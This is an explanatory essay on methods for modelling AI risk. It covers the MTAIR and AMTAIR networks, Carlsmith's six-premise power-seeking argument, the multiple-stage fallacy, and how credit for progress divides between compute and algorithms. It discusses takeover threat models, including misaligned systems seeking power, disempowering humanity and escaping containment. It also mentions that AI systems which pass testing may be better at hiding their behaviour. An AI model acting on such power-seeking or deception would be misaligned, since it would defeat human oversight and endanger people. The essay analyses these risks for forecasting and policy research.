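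Researchers who use databases of AI incidents risk this error. Adjusting statistically for whether an incident occurred can produce the same false pattern as studying only cases where one did. Holding every available variable fixed is therefore risky, because although it removes the distortion from common causes, it also blocks effects that run through mediators and creates false links through common effects.

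### The MTAIR project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) team based its map of the debate on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map's central event is the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team regards as the likely cause of transformative change.

The map consists of modules, most of which contain their own network. The input modules cover hardware, progress in AI research, neuroscience, the race to build HLMI, and analogies with cases such as human evolution. They feed into modules on the possible routes to HLMI, how quickly capabilities would grow once it exists, and whether training could produce systems with goals of their own. Other modules represent safety research programmes. The outputs are the ways HLMI's arrival could end in catastrophe.

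Each node inside a module stands for a hypothesis or a quantity, and the software combines nodes with logical operators such as AND and OR, or with more complicated formulas. The team planned to ask experts for probabilities, which users could replace with their own. The software would then repeatedly draw random values from those probabilities and count how often each outcome occurred.

An arrow in MTAIR's map means that information about one node changes the estimate for another, whether or not the first causes the second. Someone who becomes convinced that human intelligence evolved suddenly might raise their estimate of sudden progress in AI, but no policy can change how humans evolved. With its numbers filled in, the map could produce a forecast, but a modeller who wanted to use it to weight interventions would first have to pick out the causal arrows.

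*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* describes the output end of the map, where many of the social factors enter. The technical failure, misaligned HLMI, occurs only if someone builds HLMI, nobody aligns it in advance, and nobody corrects it along the way. Catastrophe can follow if one project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to neutralise any opposition. Governments, laws and norms appear as "governing systems" that might stop the leading project from amassing that power. The people running the project can also cause the catastrophe deliberately with a system that does what they want.

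The model also includes three ways humanity could lose control without any project winning such an advantage. In the first, AI systems steer civilisation off course by pursuing poor substitutes for what people want. In the second, misaligned systems collectively take power. Both would probably require a society that already depends on AI, and in the model, a strong incentive to take humans out of decisions makes that dependence more likely. In the third, AI systems do what their users want, but competition between the users destroys most of what they value.

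Faster economic growth after HLMI is a common cause in this part of the map, because it both widens the leading project's advantage over its rivals and makes society more likely to depend on AI. A modeller who estimated the chance of a decisive advantage and the chance of dependence separately would miss that link.

In this part of the map, laws and norms act only as a check on the concentration of power. But laws might also slow development and give researchers more time to correct mistakes. Unless the upstream modules include an arrow for that, the map will capture only something like the direct effect of −0.2 in the example above, not the full −0.5.

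The team acknowledges that much of its work is unfinished. The logic of the loss-of-control models is more binary than the team thinks is justified. The models also omit the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control, and worlds in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not.

The biggest gap was in the numerical estimates. When the team published *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, it had run only internal tests of its methods for questioning experts. It had decided not to start with probabilities, because experts may mean different things by a term such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Instead it tried pile sorting, a technique from anthropology and sociology in which people sort cards labelled with the field's terms into groups and explain their groupings. The team had found no way to summarise the results except through long qualitative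 discussion.

Starting with concepts makes sense if experts disagree about the causal arrows as well as the probabilities. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* makes this point about emerging technologies and their effects on society, and contrasts them with elections, where averaging people's forecasts is already useful. If two experts have different diagrams in mind, the average of their conditional probabilities may not describe anything either of them believes.

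### Extracting diagrams automatically

Drawing these networks by hand is slow. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis by Meyer (2025), presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to draw them. The system first turns a text into a list of claims and the links between them. It then obtains the probabilities those links require and assembles a Bayesian network. Because the two stages are separate, a person can check the links before the system adds probabilities.

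The thesis chapter *AMTAIR* gives an example with Carlsmith's argument as the input. One node is the decision to deploy an AI system that may be misaligned. With strong incentives, the probability of deployment is 90 per cent if the system deceives people and 75 per cent if it doesn't. With weak incentives, the figures are 60 and 30 per cent. Weakening the incentives therefore lowers the probability by 30 percentage points if the system deceives people and by 45 if it doesn't. An analyst could use these numbers if the language model has represented the argument correctly.

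The evidence that it does is thin. For comparison, two people each spent four to six hours extracting networks by hand from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. They agreed almost perfectly on the main causes and links, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. According to the chapter, AMTAIR took under two minutes on the same paper.

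These results are better evidence about the human extractors than about the software. *Bucknall Case Study*, an appendix to the thesis, describes only what the automated system would probably do and gives no score for its accuracy. The chapter mentions structural accuracy of 70 to 80 per cent only as a level at which the system might be useful. Even the agreement between the two people is hard to assess, because the two networks printed in the appendix match almost word for word, including the node descriptions, which would be surprising if the people had worked separately.

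A sample of the system's output also contains an arithmetic error. It gives a 20.8 per cent chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity, and a 95 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if that happens. The chance of catastrophe should be about 20 per cent, but the sample gives 5 per cent. A simple check of each probability against the ones it depends on would have caught this.

The hand-drawn network has a double-counting problem of its own. Its node for AI compromising political decision-making is a common cause of nuclear war, pandemics and climate catastrophe. That node also feeds one called near-term AI, which is described as an intermediate risk factor, meaning that it acts through other risks, but which has its own arrow to existential risk. Suppose compromised decision-making adds 2 points of existential risk through war, pandemics and climate. If someone also puts those 2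 points on the arrow from near-term AI, the network will count 4 points.

Missing arrows may be harder to notice. *Discussion*, a later chapter of the thesis, gives the example of a sentence saying that current methods might achieve alignment but that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient. The system might extract one claim about alignment and another about incentives but lose the connection between them, which is the important part for anyone weighting technology against incentives. The chapter suggests adding hidden common causes as extra nodes, such as a research culture that influences both progress in capabilities and investment in safety. It also acknowledges that feedback loops need other kinds of model, and leaves adversarial testing of the system to future work.

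### Modelling risks one at a time

A modeller can draw a separate pathway for each kind of catastrophe instead of one large network. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does this for six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each pathway runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence, with no probabilities assigned. In the biological example, a developer releases an AI tool for designing biological agents, and a malicious actor uses the tool to make and release such an agent.

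Separate pathways help identify specific safeguards. In the biological case, developers can limit the tool's capabilities and health authorities can prepare for a pandemic. In the geopolitical case, Chin thinks the useful measures have more to do with managing relations between states than with how developers build AI.

Separating the pathways also hides common causes. In Chin's description, a race to develop AI starts only the geopolitical pathway. But a race could also lead developers to release biological tools and hacking systems with less testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that calming the race would cut the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point through fewer wars, and by half a point each through biological weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. A modeller who used the six pathways as drawn would count only the 1 point from fewer wars, while one who used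 a joint diagram would count all 2.5.

The pathways also overlap in their consequences. Chin lists more international conflict among the consequences of cyberattacks, and war is also the consequence of the geopolitical pathway. In the example of sudden loss of control, the AI system makes biological weapons. Someone who estimated the six risks separately and added them up could count the same war or pandemic twice. Chin acknowledges that real risks are far more interconnected than the separate analyses suggest. Chin's example, an AI race that leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system, belongs to at least two of the six categories.

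To combine the pathways, a modeller can draw the shared causes first, connect each one to every pathway it affects, and then assign each catastrophe to a single category, such as the event that started it. Combining quantitative models requires the same steps. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* proposes a method for quantifying AI risk and demonstrates it with nine probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyberattacks. If AI systems are better at finding software flaws than the modellers assumed, several of the nine estimates could be too low at once.

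## Checking whether the factors can be multiplied as if independent

Many AI risk models multiply factors to get their total, and modellers often justify this by calling the factors independent. "Independent" has at least three meanings, and two factors can be independent in one sense but not in another.

In statistics, two factors are independent if knowing the level of one doesn't help you predict the level of the other. (For factors with only two levels, this is the same as being uncorrelated.) People also call factors independent when they don't interact, meaning that changing one has the same effect on the risk whatever the level of the other. A third use of the word is for factors that someone can change one at a time.

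A country's stock of AI chips and the strength of its AI regulator are uncorrelated if countries with many chips are as likely to have a strong regulator as countries with few. The two factors can still interact, because a strong regulator prevents more harm where there are more powerful systems to inspect. Even if the wish to win a technological race makes them correlated, as in the earlier example, a parliament could strengthen the regulator without reducing the number of chips. But if licence fees from data centres paid for the inspectors, a cap on chips would also shrink the regulator.

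Each sense of independence justifies a different calculation. A modeller can multiply the plain probabilities of two events if the events are uncorrelated. A modeller can multiply the effects of two factors only if each factor changes the risk by the same proportion at every level of the other. In the two-by-two table used earlier, high compute quadruples the risk when institutions are strong, and weak institutions triple it when compute is low. Multiplying those effects would give a risk of 12 per cent when compute is high and institutions are weak, but the table gives 20 per cent. A policy that halves the probability of one step in a chain halves the overall risk only if it doesn't change the probabilities of the other steps.

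### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is a good test case because he published every number in it. It concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each premise has a deadline of 2070.

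| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
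| Damage: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. When he tried low and high values for every premise, his estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, looked for the revised premises behind Carlsmith's increase to more than 10 per cent in May 2022 and found none. We therefore can't tell from the revision whether Carlsmith had become more worried about the technology or about the institutions around it.

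The multiplication itself doesn't assume independence. Each probability is conditional on the premises before it, and for any three events it is always true that

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The 65 per cent probability of damage, for instance, applies only to worlds where people can build APS systems, want to, and find safe ones much harder to build. The argument's form is valid, but critics dispute whether anyone can give numbers that fully account for the earlier premises.

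The product also doesn't show which premises matter most. Cutting any one of the six probabilities by 1 per cent cuts the total by 1 per cent, and setting any one of them to zero removes all 5.1 percentage points. To rank the premises, a modeller has to ask how far each probability could change and what would change it.

### Incentives and institutions inside the premises

Carlsmith gives incentives their own premise, but the 80 per cent he assigns to it mostly reflects whether planning and strategic awareness are useful enough for people to want systems that have them. Competitive pressure enters later, when he explains his figure for alignment difficulty. There he lists regulation, liability and public backlash as reasons for a company not to deploy a doubtful system, and competition as a reason some companies might knowingly deploy one.

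Carlsmith's figure for damage depends on the same forces. Regulation and market pressure would push developers to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But many developers will have access to the technology, some will be less careful than others, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. For disempowerment, he asks whether the world would respond well after such a disaster. Governments might pass laws, sign agreements or ban some systems, just as several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. However, if safe systems cost more or perform worse than risky ones, cautious developers will be at a competitive disadvantage unless governments coordinate.

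Institutions therefore affect at least three of the six numbers, and none of the six measures their total weight. Treating the 80 per cent as "the incentives factor" would leave out most of the competition between developers.

A policy aimed at one premise can also change another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mandatory testing halves the probability of damage from 65 to 32.5 per cent. If nothing else changed, the overall risk would fall from 5.1 to 2.6 per cent. But testing catches the clumsiest systems first, and those that pass may be better at hiding their behaviour. If that raises the probability of disempowerment from 40 to 60 per cent, the overall risk is 3.9 per cent, so the policy cuts the risk by a quarter instead of half.

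### What a shared cause does to a product

Suppose two steps each have an average probability of 0.5. Multiplying them gives a 0.25 chance of both. But suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world, a bad one where each step has a probability of 0.9 and a good one where each has a probability of 0.1. The steps are independent within each world, so the chance of both is 0.81 in the bad world and 0.01 in the good one, which averages to 0.41.

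The chain rule gives the same answer if the modeller conditions properly. Once the first step has happened, the world is 90 per cent likely to be the bad one. The probability of the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so the probability of both steps is 0.5 × 0.82, or 0.41. It is a mistake to keep using 0.5 for the second step after assuming that the first one happened, and the resulting error grows with the length of the chain. For six steps, multiplying the averages gives 1.6 per cent, while the true figure is 27 per cent.

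The same thing could happen in Carlsmith's argument. Suppose institutions are equally likely to turn out strong or weak, and affect three of the premises as follows. The numbers are invented, but their averages match his.

| Premise | Strong institutions | Weak institutions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Damage | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 15% | 65% | 40% |

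With the other three premises unchanged, the overall risk is 0.7 per cent if institutions are strong and 15.9 per cent if they are weak. The average of these two risks is 8.3 per cent, whereas multiplying the average probabilities of the premises gives 5.1 per cent. Correctly conditioned estimates would be 74 per cent for damage and 57 per cent for disempowerment, because worlds that reach those stages usually have weak institutions. The calculation also gives a weight for institutions that can't be derived from the original six numbers, namely the 15-point difference in risk between the two cases.

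This doesn't show that Carlsmith's figure is too low, since he may already have allowed for the connection. A shared cause can also make the chance of both steps lower than the product of their separate probabilities. If the steps have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one world and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other, the chance of both is 0.09. A series of frightening accidents could have this effect by making heavy damage more likely while provoking a response that stops it from spreading.

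Shared causes instead lower the chance of a catastrophe when any one of several events would be enough to cause it. With two independent events at 0.5 each, the chance of at least one is 0.75. In the example with two kinds of world, it is 0.59, because the events tend to happen together or not at all.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that long chains of probabilities usually mislead, and he calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his diagnosis, which begins with the failure to use conditional probabilities. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's six-stage forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that Silver's reasoning implied that once Trump had passed four stages, his chance of passing the other two was 0.5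 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. Trump had passed four by late March, when, according to the same entry, prediction markets put his chance at 75 per cent. A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. The entry allows that a low estimate at the start may still have been reasonable.

A long chain doesn't prove the error, though. Yudkowsky also criticised Kaufman's estimates of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. *The multiple stage fallacy* includes Kaufman's reply that he had conditioned every estimate on the earlier failures not happening, but hadn't made this clear.

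Carlsmith names three ways that multiplying the probabilities of several premises could bias the answer. People may find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true. They may avoid very high probabilities, in which case every extra premise lowers the answer. And the conclusion might be true even if a premise is false. He therefore tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gives about 5 per cent. This is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter, because he already knew the longer version and had tried to make the two consistent.

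The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that people who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near one half. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.5 per cent, and multiplying three gives about 12.5 per cent, whatever the topic. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two. Soares thinks that if the first steps of such a chain come true, the same underlying force is probably driving all of them, so the later probabilities should be close to 1.

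Soares's own numbers for the three-premise version are 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. For the six-premise version he gets 69 per cent. The two answers should agree, and Soares takes the gap as a sign that he also fell for the fallacy a little. But the gap is only 8 points, while his three-premise estimate is 72 points above Carlsmith's. Most of their disagreement must come from what they believe about AI, including how hard it is to make safe.

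Soares also thinks catastrophe could happen in more ways than the premises allow. For instance, people might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if it didn't look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith agrees that there are other ways, and calls his figure a lower bound for that reason. But he doubts that they make up close to half of the risk, since almost any story of AI taking power includes trillion-dollar damage and the disempowerment of humanity.

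*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of the fallacy, in which a long list of ways for something to happen makes it look too likely. Soares makes the same point about Carlsmith's reworded version, which lists ways for humanity to be safe. Six such ways at one half each would put the chance of safety at 63 in 64. He suggests instead listing things that survival requires, such as twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent for these would give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that survival doesn't strictly require all three. For example, a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem.

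*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related objection that the premises treat safety as the absence of a catastrophe, when it may instead require reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. On that view, avoiding a catastrophe in 2040 would not be enough to make the world safe, because one could still happen in 2041.

Carlsmith's broader reply is that some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery, and a forecaster has to judge how many. He thinks the arrival of the technology, the difficulty of alignment and the failure of the response are separate enough that three premises is close to the minimum. However, he was considering a higher figure for disempowerment, because trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment may be more strongly correlated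 than he had assumed.

He also distinguishes correlations in the world from correlations in a forecaster's beliefs. Whether alignment is technically easy seems to have little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives. But someone may believe both that alignment is hard and that powerful AI will arrive soon because they trust a theorist who holds both views. If they learn that the theorist was right about one, they should become more confident about the other. A forecast should account for both kinds of correlation, but only a correlation in the world can point to something a policy could change.

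Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds a similar problem in a model where catastrophe happens only if every one of several layers of protection against AI fails. He argues that, because of how the layers relate to one another, even someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give catastrophe a higher probability than first seems warranted. If a single weakness, such as a government captured by the AI industry, can weaken several layers at once, adding layers helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

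### A simulation on Carlsmith's structure

Bates reached a much lower estimate by focusing on how much people disagree about each step. He surveyed 42 readers of three online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. He followed Carlsmith's structure but dropped the 2070 deadline, assumed that advanced AI is invented, and excluded cases where someone deliberately tells an AI system to cause the catastrophe.

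He then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, the computer drew one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random, so the answers could come from different people, and multiplied the six together. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used this method in 2018 to explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3 per cent, and about 5 per cent gave a risk of 50 per cent or more. One low answer is enough to make the product small, because the other answers are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. Bates's headline figure of 1.6 per cent is the geometric mean of the odds, an average that very small values pull down strongly. The ordinary average of the simulations is about 9.6 per cent.

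The ordinary average is the better summary for making a decision. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 49 per cent or 1 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is then 25 per cent, which is the figure a fair bet would use. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9 per cent. Bates defends the geometric mean as a way of pooling forecasts from different people, which is a separate task. He also says that the spread of results matters more than either average.

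The method assumes that a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others. If one respondent gives 0.9 for all six steps and another gives 0.1, multiplying each person's answers and averaging the two products gives 27 per cent. If the simulation instead draws each answer at random from either person, the average is 1.6 per cent, because most of the simulated people are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others. The earlier example of a shared cause works the same way, with two worlds instead of two people.

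Bates tested the independence assumption after readers raised the issue. When he kept each person's answers together, the ordinary average rose from 9.6 to 17.3 per cent, and the geometric figure rose from 1.6 to 2.3 per cent. Mixing answers from different people had therefore lowered the average risk by almost half. He had already described the method as very sensitive to correlation, but he argued that the correlations in his survey were modest and mostly involved the question about alignment. He also merged some of the steps that overlapped most, and low-risk results remained common.

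The simulation shows that a single estimate can hide a very wide range of views. It's much weaker evidence that the risk is low, because the spread of opinion among 42 volunteers doesn't measure the actual risk.

Whether people could contain a misaligned system was among the questions that best separated its low-risk simulations from its high-risk ones. Experts thought containment would fail about three times in four, and non-experts about half the time. Containment depends partly on institutions, so research on how governments and companies would respond might narrow the forecast more than another estimate of how useful AI agents will be.

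### Remedies and their costs

A modeller who suspects a shared cause can make it a variable, as in the example with strong and weak institutions. The modeller must then estimate the probability of each step separately for each level of that variable, multiply the probabilities within each level, and average the results across levels. Carlsmith recommends something close to this. He says that if Trump's skill as a campaigner linked the stages of his nomination, forecasters should have considered that skill directly, while leaving some chance that Trump would win without it.

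Carlsmith suggests the speed of AI progress and the general competence of civilisation as candidates for the shared factor. Adding shared factors means estimating more probabilities. Six premises need six probabilities without a shared factor, thirteen with one two-level factor, and up to fifty-five with three such factors. Even then, the steps may remain correlated for reasons the modeller hasn't thought of.

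A modeller who uses scenarios needs fewer numbers. They describe a handful of complete futures, such as rapid progress with weak coordination, give each a probability and estimate the risk within it. The scenarios then account for correlations between the factors. But the scenarios must cover every possibility without overlapping, so one usually ends up as a vague "everything else". People also tend to overestimate the probability of detailed scenarios. If two scenarios differ in both compute and regulation, comparing them doesn't show which factor changed the risk.

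It is also possible to put a number on the correlation itself. For two events that each have probability p and whose correlation is r, the chance of both is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 0.5 and r at 0.64, this gives the 0.41 from the earlier example. Six steps have fifteen pairs, and even fifteen correct correlations don't determine the probability that all six steps happen. If three steps each have a probability of 0.5 and every pair has a joint probability of 0.41, the probability of all three could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.41. As with the correlated inputs earlier, a correlation can improve a forecast but doesn't show what a policy would do.

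The easiest check is to estimate the outcome directly and compare it with the product. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* did this with Carlsmith's 5 per cent. They noted that it implies about 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which they found far too confident. Carlsmith replied in another comment on the report that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how many things the claim requires.

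Direct estimates also differ too much to serve as a standard. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and AI experts who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. A product of 5 per cent would look far too low to the worried group and far too high to the sceptics.

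The comparison is more useful within one person's beliefs. Someone whose product is 5 per cent but whose direct estimate is 20 per cent has contradicted themselves, and can go back through the steps to look for the cause. If they pictured an average government at the correction step, when the earlier steps had already made a weak one likely, they should raise their estimate for that step. If they can't find any step to change, the direct estimate may be wrong.

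## Dividing credit between compute and algorithms

Compute and algorithmic efficiency are the best-measured pair of factors in AI risk models, so they are a good test of whether two factors can be multiplied. Many forecasters multiply them and call the result effective compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, they count each chip as two. This works only if the method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones.

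### Assuming a constant multiplier

Much of the later work responds to an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known formula for how a model's prediction error L falls as the model grows:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially over time. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so they could fit the formula to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given error falls. They found that the compute needed halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent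 confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms would have become about 22,000 times more efficient. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute would have grown about 22 billion-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale, where compute accounts for 58 per cent of the growth.

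Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide credit for the fall in prediction error from one model to a later one. This method averages each factor's contribution over the orders in which the factors could change. Compute got 60 to 95 per cent of the credit and algorithms got the rest. The split depends heavily on which models are compared. Algorithms got about 41 per cent of the credit for the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 5 per cent for the improvement from a 2018 Transformer, the design behind most current language models, to GPT-2 a year later.

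Newer data show a similar share for compute at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic advances shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to compute. Across all the models, however, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores, because companies and individual models differ so much in efficiency. The two figures don't conflict, because explaining performance at the frontier is different from explaining variation across models.

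Both analyses assume that an algorithmic advance multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues warned that this might be wrong and noted that they had never observed an efficiency gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also tried formulas in which the exponents α and β change over time, so that the benefit of a new algorithm can depend on scale. These formulas predicted unseen models about as well as the one they chose, so their data couldn't settle the question.

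### Testing algorithms directly

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption by training models themselves. (The figures here are from the latest version, revised in 2026.) They measured each improvement by its **compute-equivalent gain**. If an old method with compute C performs as well as a new method with compute C/f, the gain is f. For example, if the old method needs 100 units of compute and the new one needs 25, the gain is 4. They let f vary with C, whereas the usual forecasts treat it as constant.

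The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to measure its effect. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A newer way of encoding word positions gave a gain of 1.44, and a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave 1.67. Changing the schedule for the size of those adjustments made less than 5 per cent difference.

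Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older design with the Transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7×. Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9× when they compared the complete modern system with the complete old one. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the product was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×.

They attribute this to the parts of a system suiting one another. A Model T engine would probably work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved. The removal weights in the earlier risk table overstated the total in a similar way.

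Some improvements are hard to test on small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for them from other research. Even with generous allowances for these improvements, the total gain at small scale was about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

### Gains that grow with compute

Most of the missing progress may come from methods that work better at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward. They measured how far each model's prediction error was above an estimated minimum of 1.9.

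The Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at 3.4 above the minimum and 29 at 2.5 above it, where both designs need more compute. Extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2017, the gain is about 77.

The fitted curves explain the pattern. The error above the minimum falls in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the gain gives

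f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. If the two exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be constant. Early and modern Transformers have nearly equal exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, so the gain between them is nearly constant.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their Chinchilla model. The efficiency gain from switching to the newer rule grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas instead of training models to measure it.

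They then extrapolated everything to a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | Yes |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | Assumed not to |
| Product | About 3,360 | |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the Transformer alone makes up 72 per cent. This reconstruction is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. Data selection, changes that Gundlach and colleagues left out, or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

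### Why the credit has no single division

These measurements show how much of the credit belongs to the interaction between compute and algorithms. According to the fitted curves, a Transformer needs about 27 times more compute to reach the second error level than the first. The table below shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match each combination, with the smaller Transformer budget set to 1 unit.

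| | 1 unit of compute | 27 units of compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 27 |
| Transformer | 7.9 | 783 |

The total gain is 783-fold. If compute grows first, it contributes a factor of 27 and the Transformer then contributes a factor of 29, so compute gets 49 per cent of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If the Transformer comes first, it contributes a factor of 7.9 and compute then contributes a factor of 99, so compute gets 69 per cent. Compute's Shapley value is the average of these two shares, 59 per cent. The shares differ by 20 percentage points because compute and the Transformer interact.

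For a policy decision, the order is usually known. The Transformer already exists, so cutting compute from 27 units to 1 loses a factor of 99. A modeller who assumed a constant multiplier would expect to lose only a factor of 27.

### The limits of the extrapolation

The Transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. By the usual formula, the biggest Transformer run used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations. The 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10^22, about 65,000 times as large.

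Over that distance, small errors in the exponents matter a lot. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent. When they held the curve fixed at 10^16 operations, where they had measurements, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead held the formula's other constant fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though this method also changes the errors predicted within the measured range. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case.

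The statistical fit is tight. The bigger concern is that the comparison may be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. They also note that nobody knows how many developers followed the older rule for dividing compute, so the 3.7 figure may overstate how much the industry gained by replacing it.

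The scale-dependent share could also be higher than 88 per cent. Most of the 2.6 in the table comes from a gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies that found this design's gains were larger and grew with compute. If the gain of 2 depends on scale, the share rises to about 97 per cent.

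Revisions have changed some of the numbers. Forethought's summary of an earlier version lists Transformer gains of about 6, 28 and 91, while the latest version lists 7.9, 29 and 77. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same research for an annual gain of 2.5 at frontier scale, while the latest version gives 2.1 for 2012 to 2023. I trust the finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, since the rise from 7.9 to 29 happened within the experiments. I wouldn't put the 352 into a risk model without a very wide range around it.

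### Progress depends on the reference model

When the gains from a better algorithm depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older model the researcher uses for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same kind of Transformer every year, each time with more compute. Its algorithms seem to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but show no improvement when compared with the company's first Transformer.

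Gundlach and colleagues calculated gains in algorithmic efficiency for a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with exponentially growing compute. Efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, because they assume the mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as those. A forecaster who extends the 63 per cent rate into the future and also adds growth in compute may be counting the same compute growth twice.

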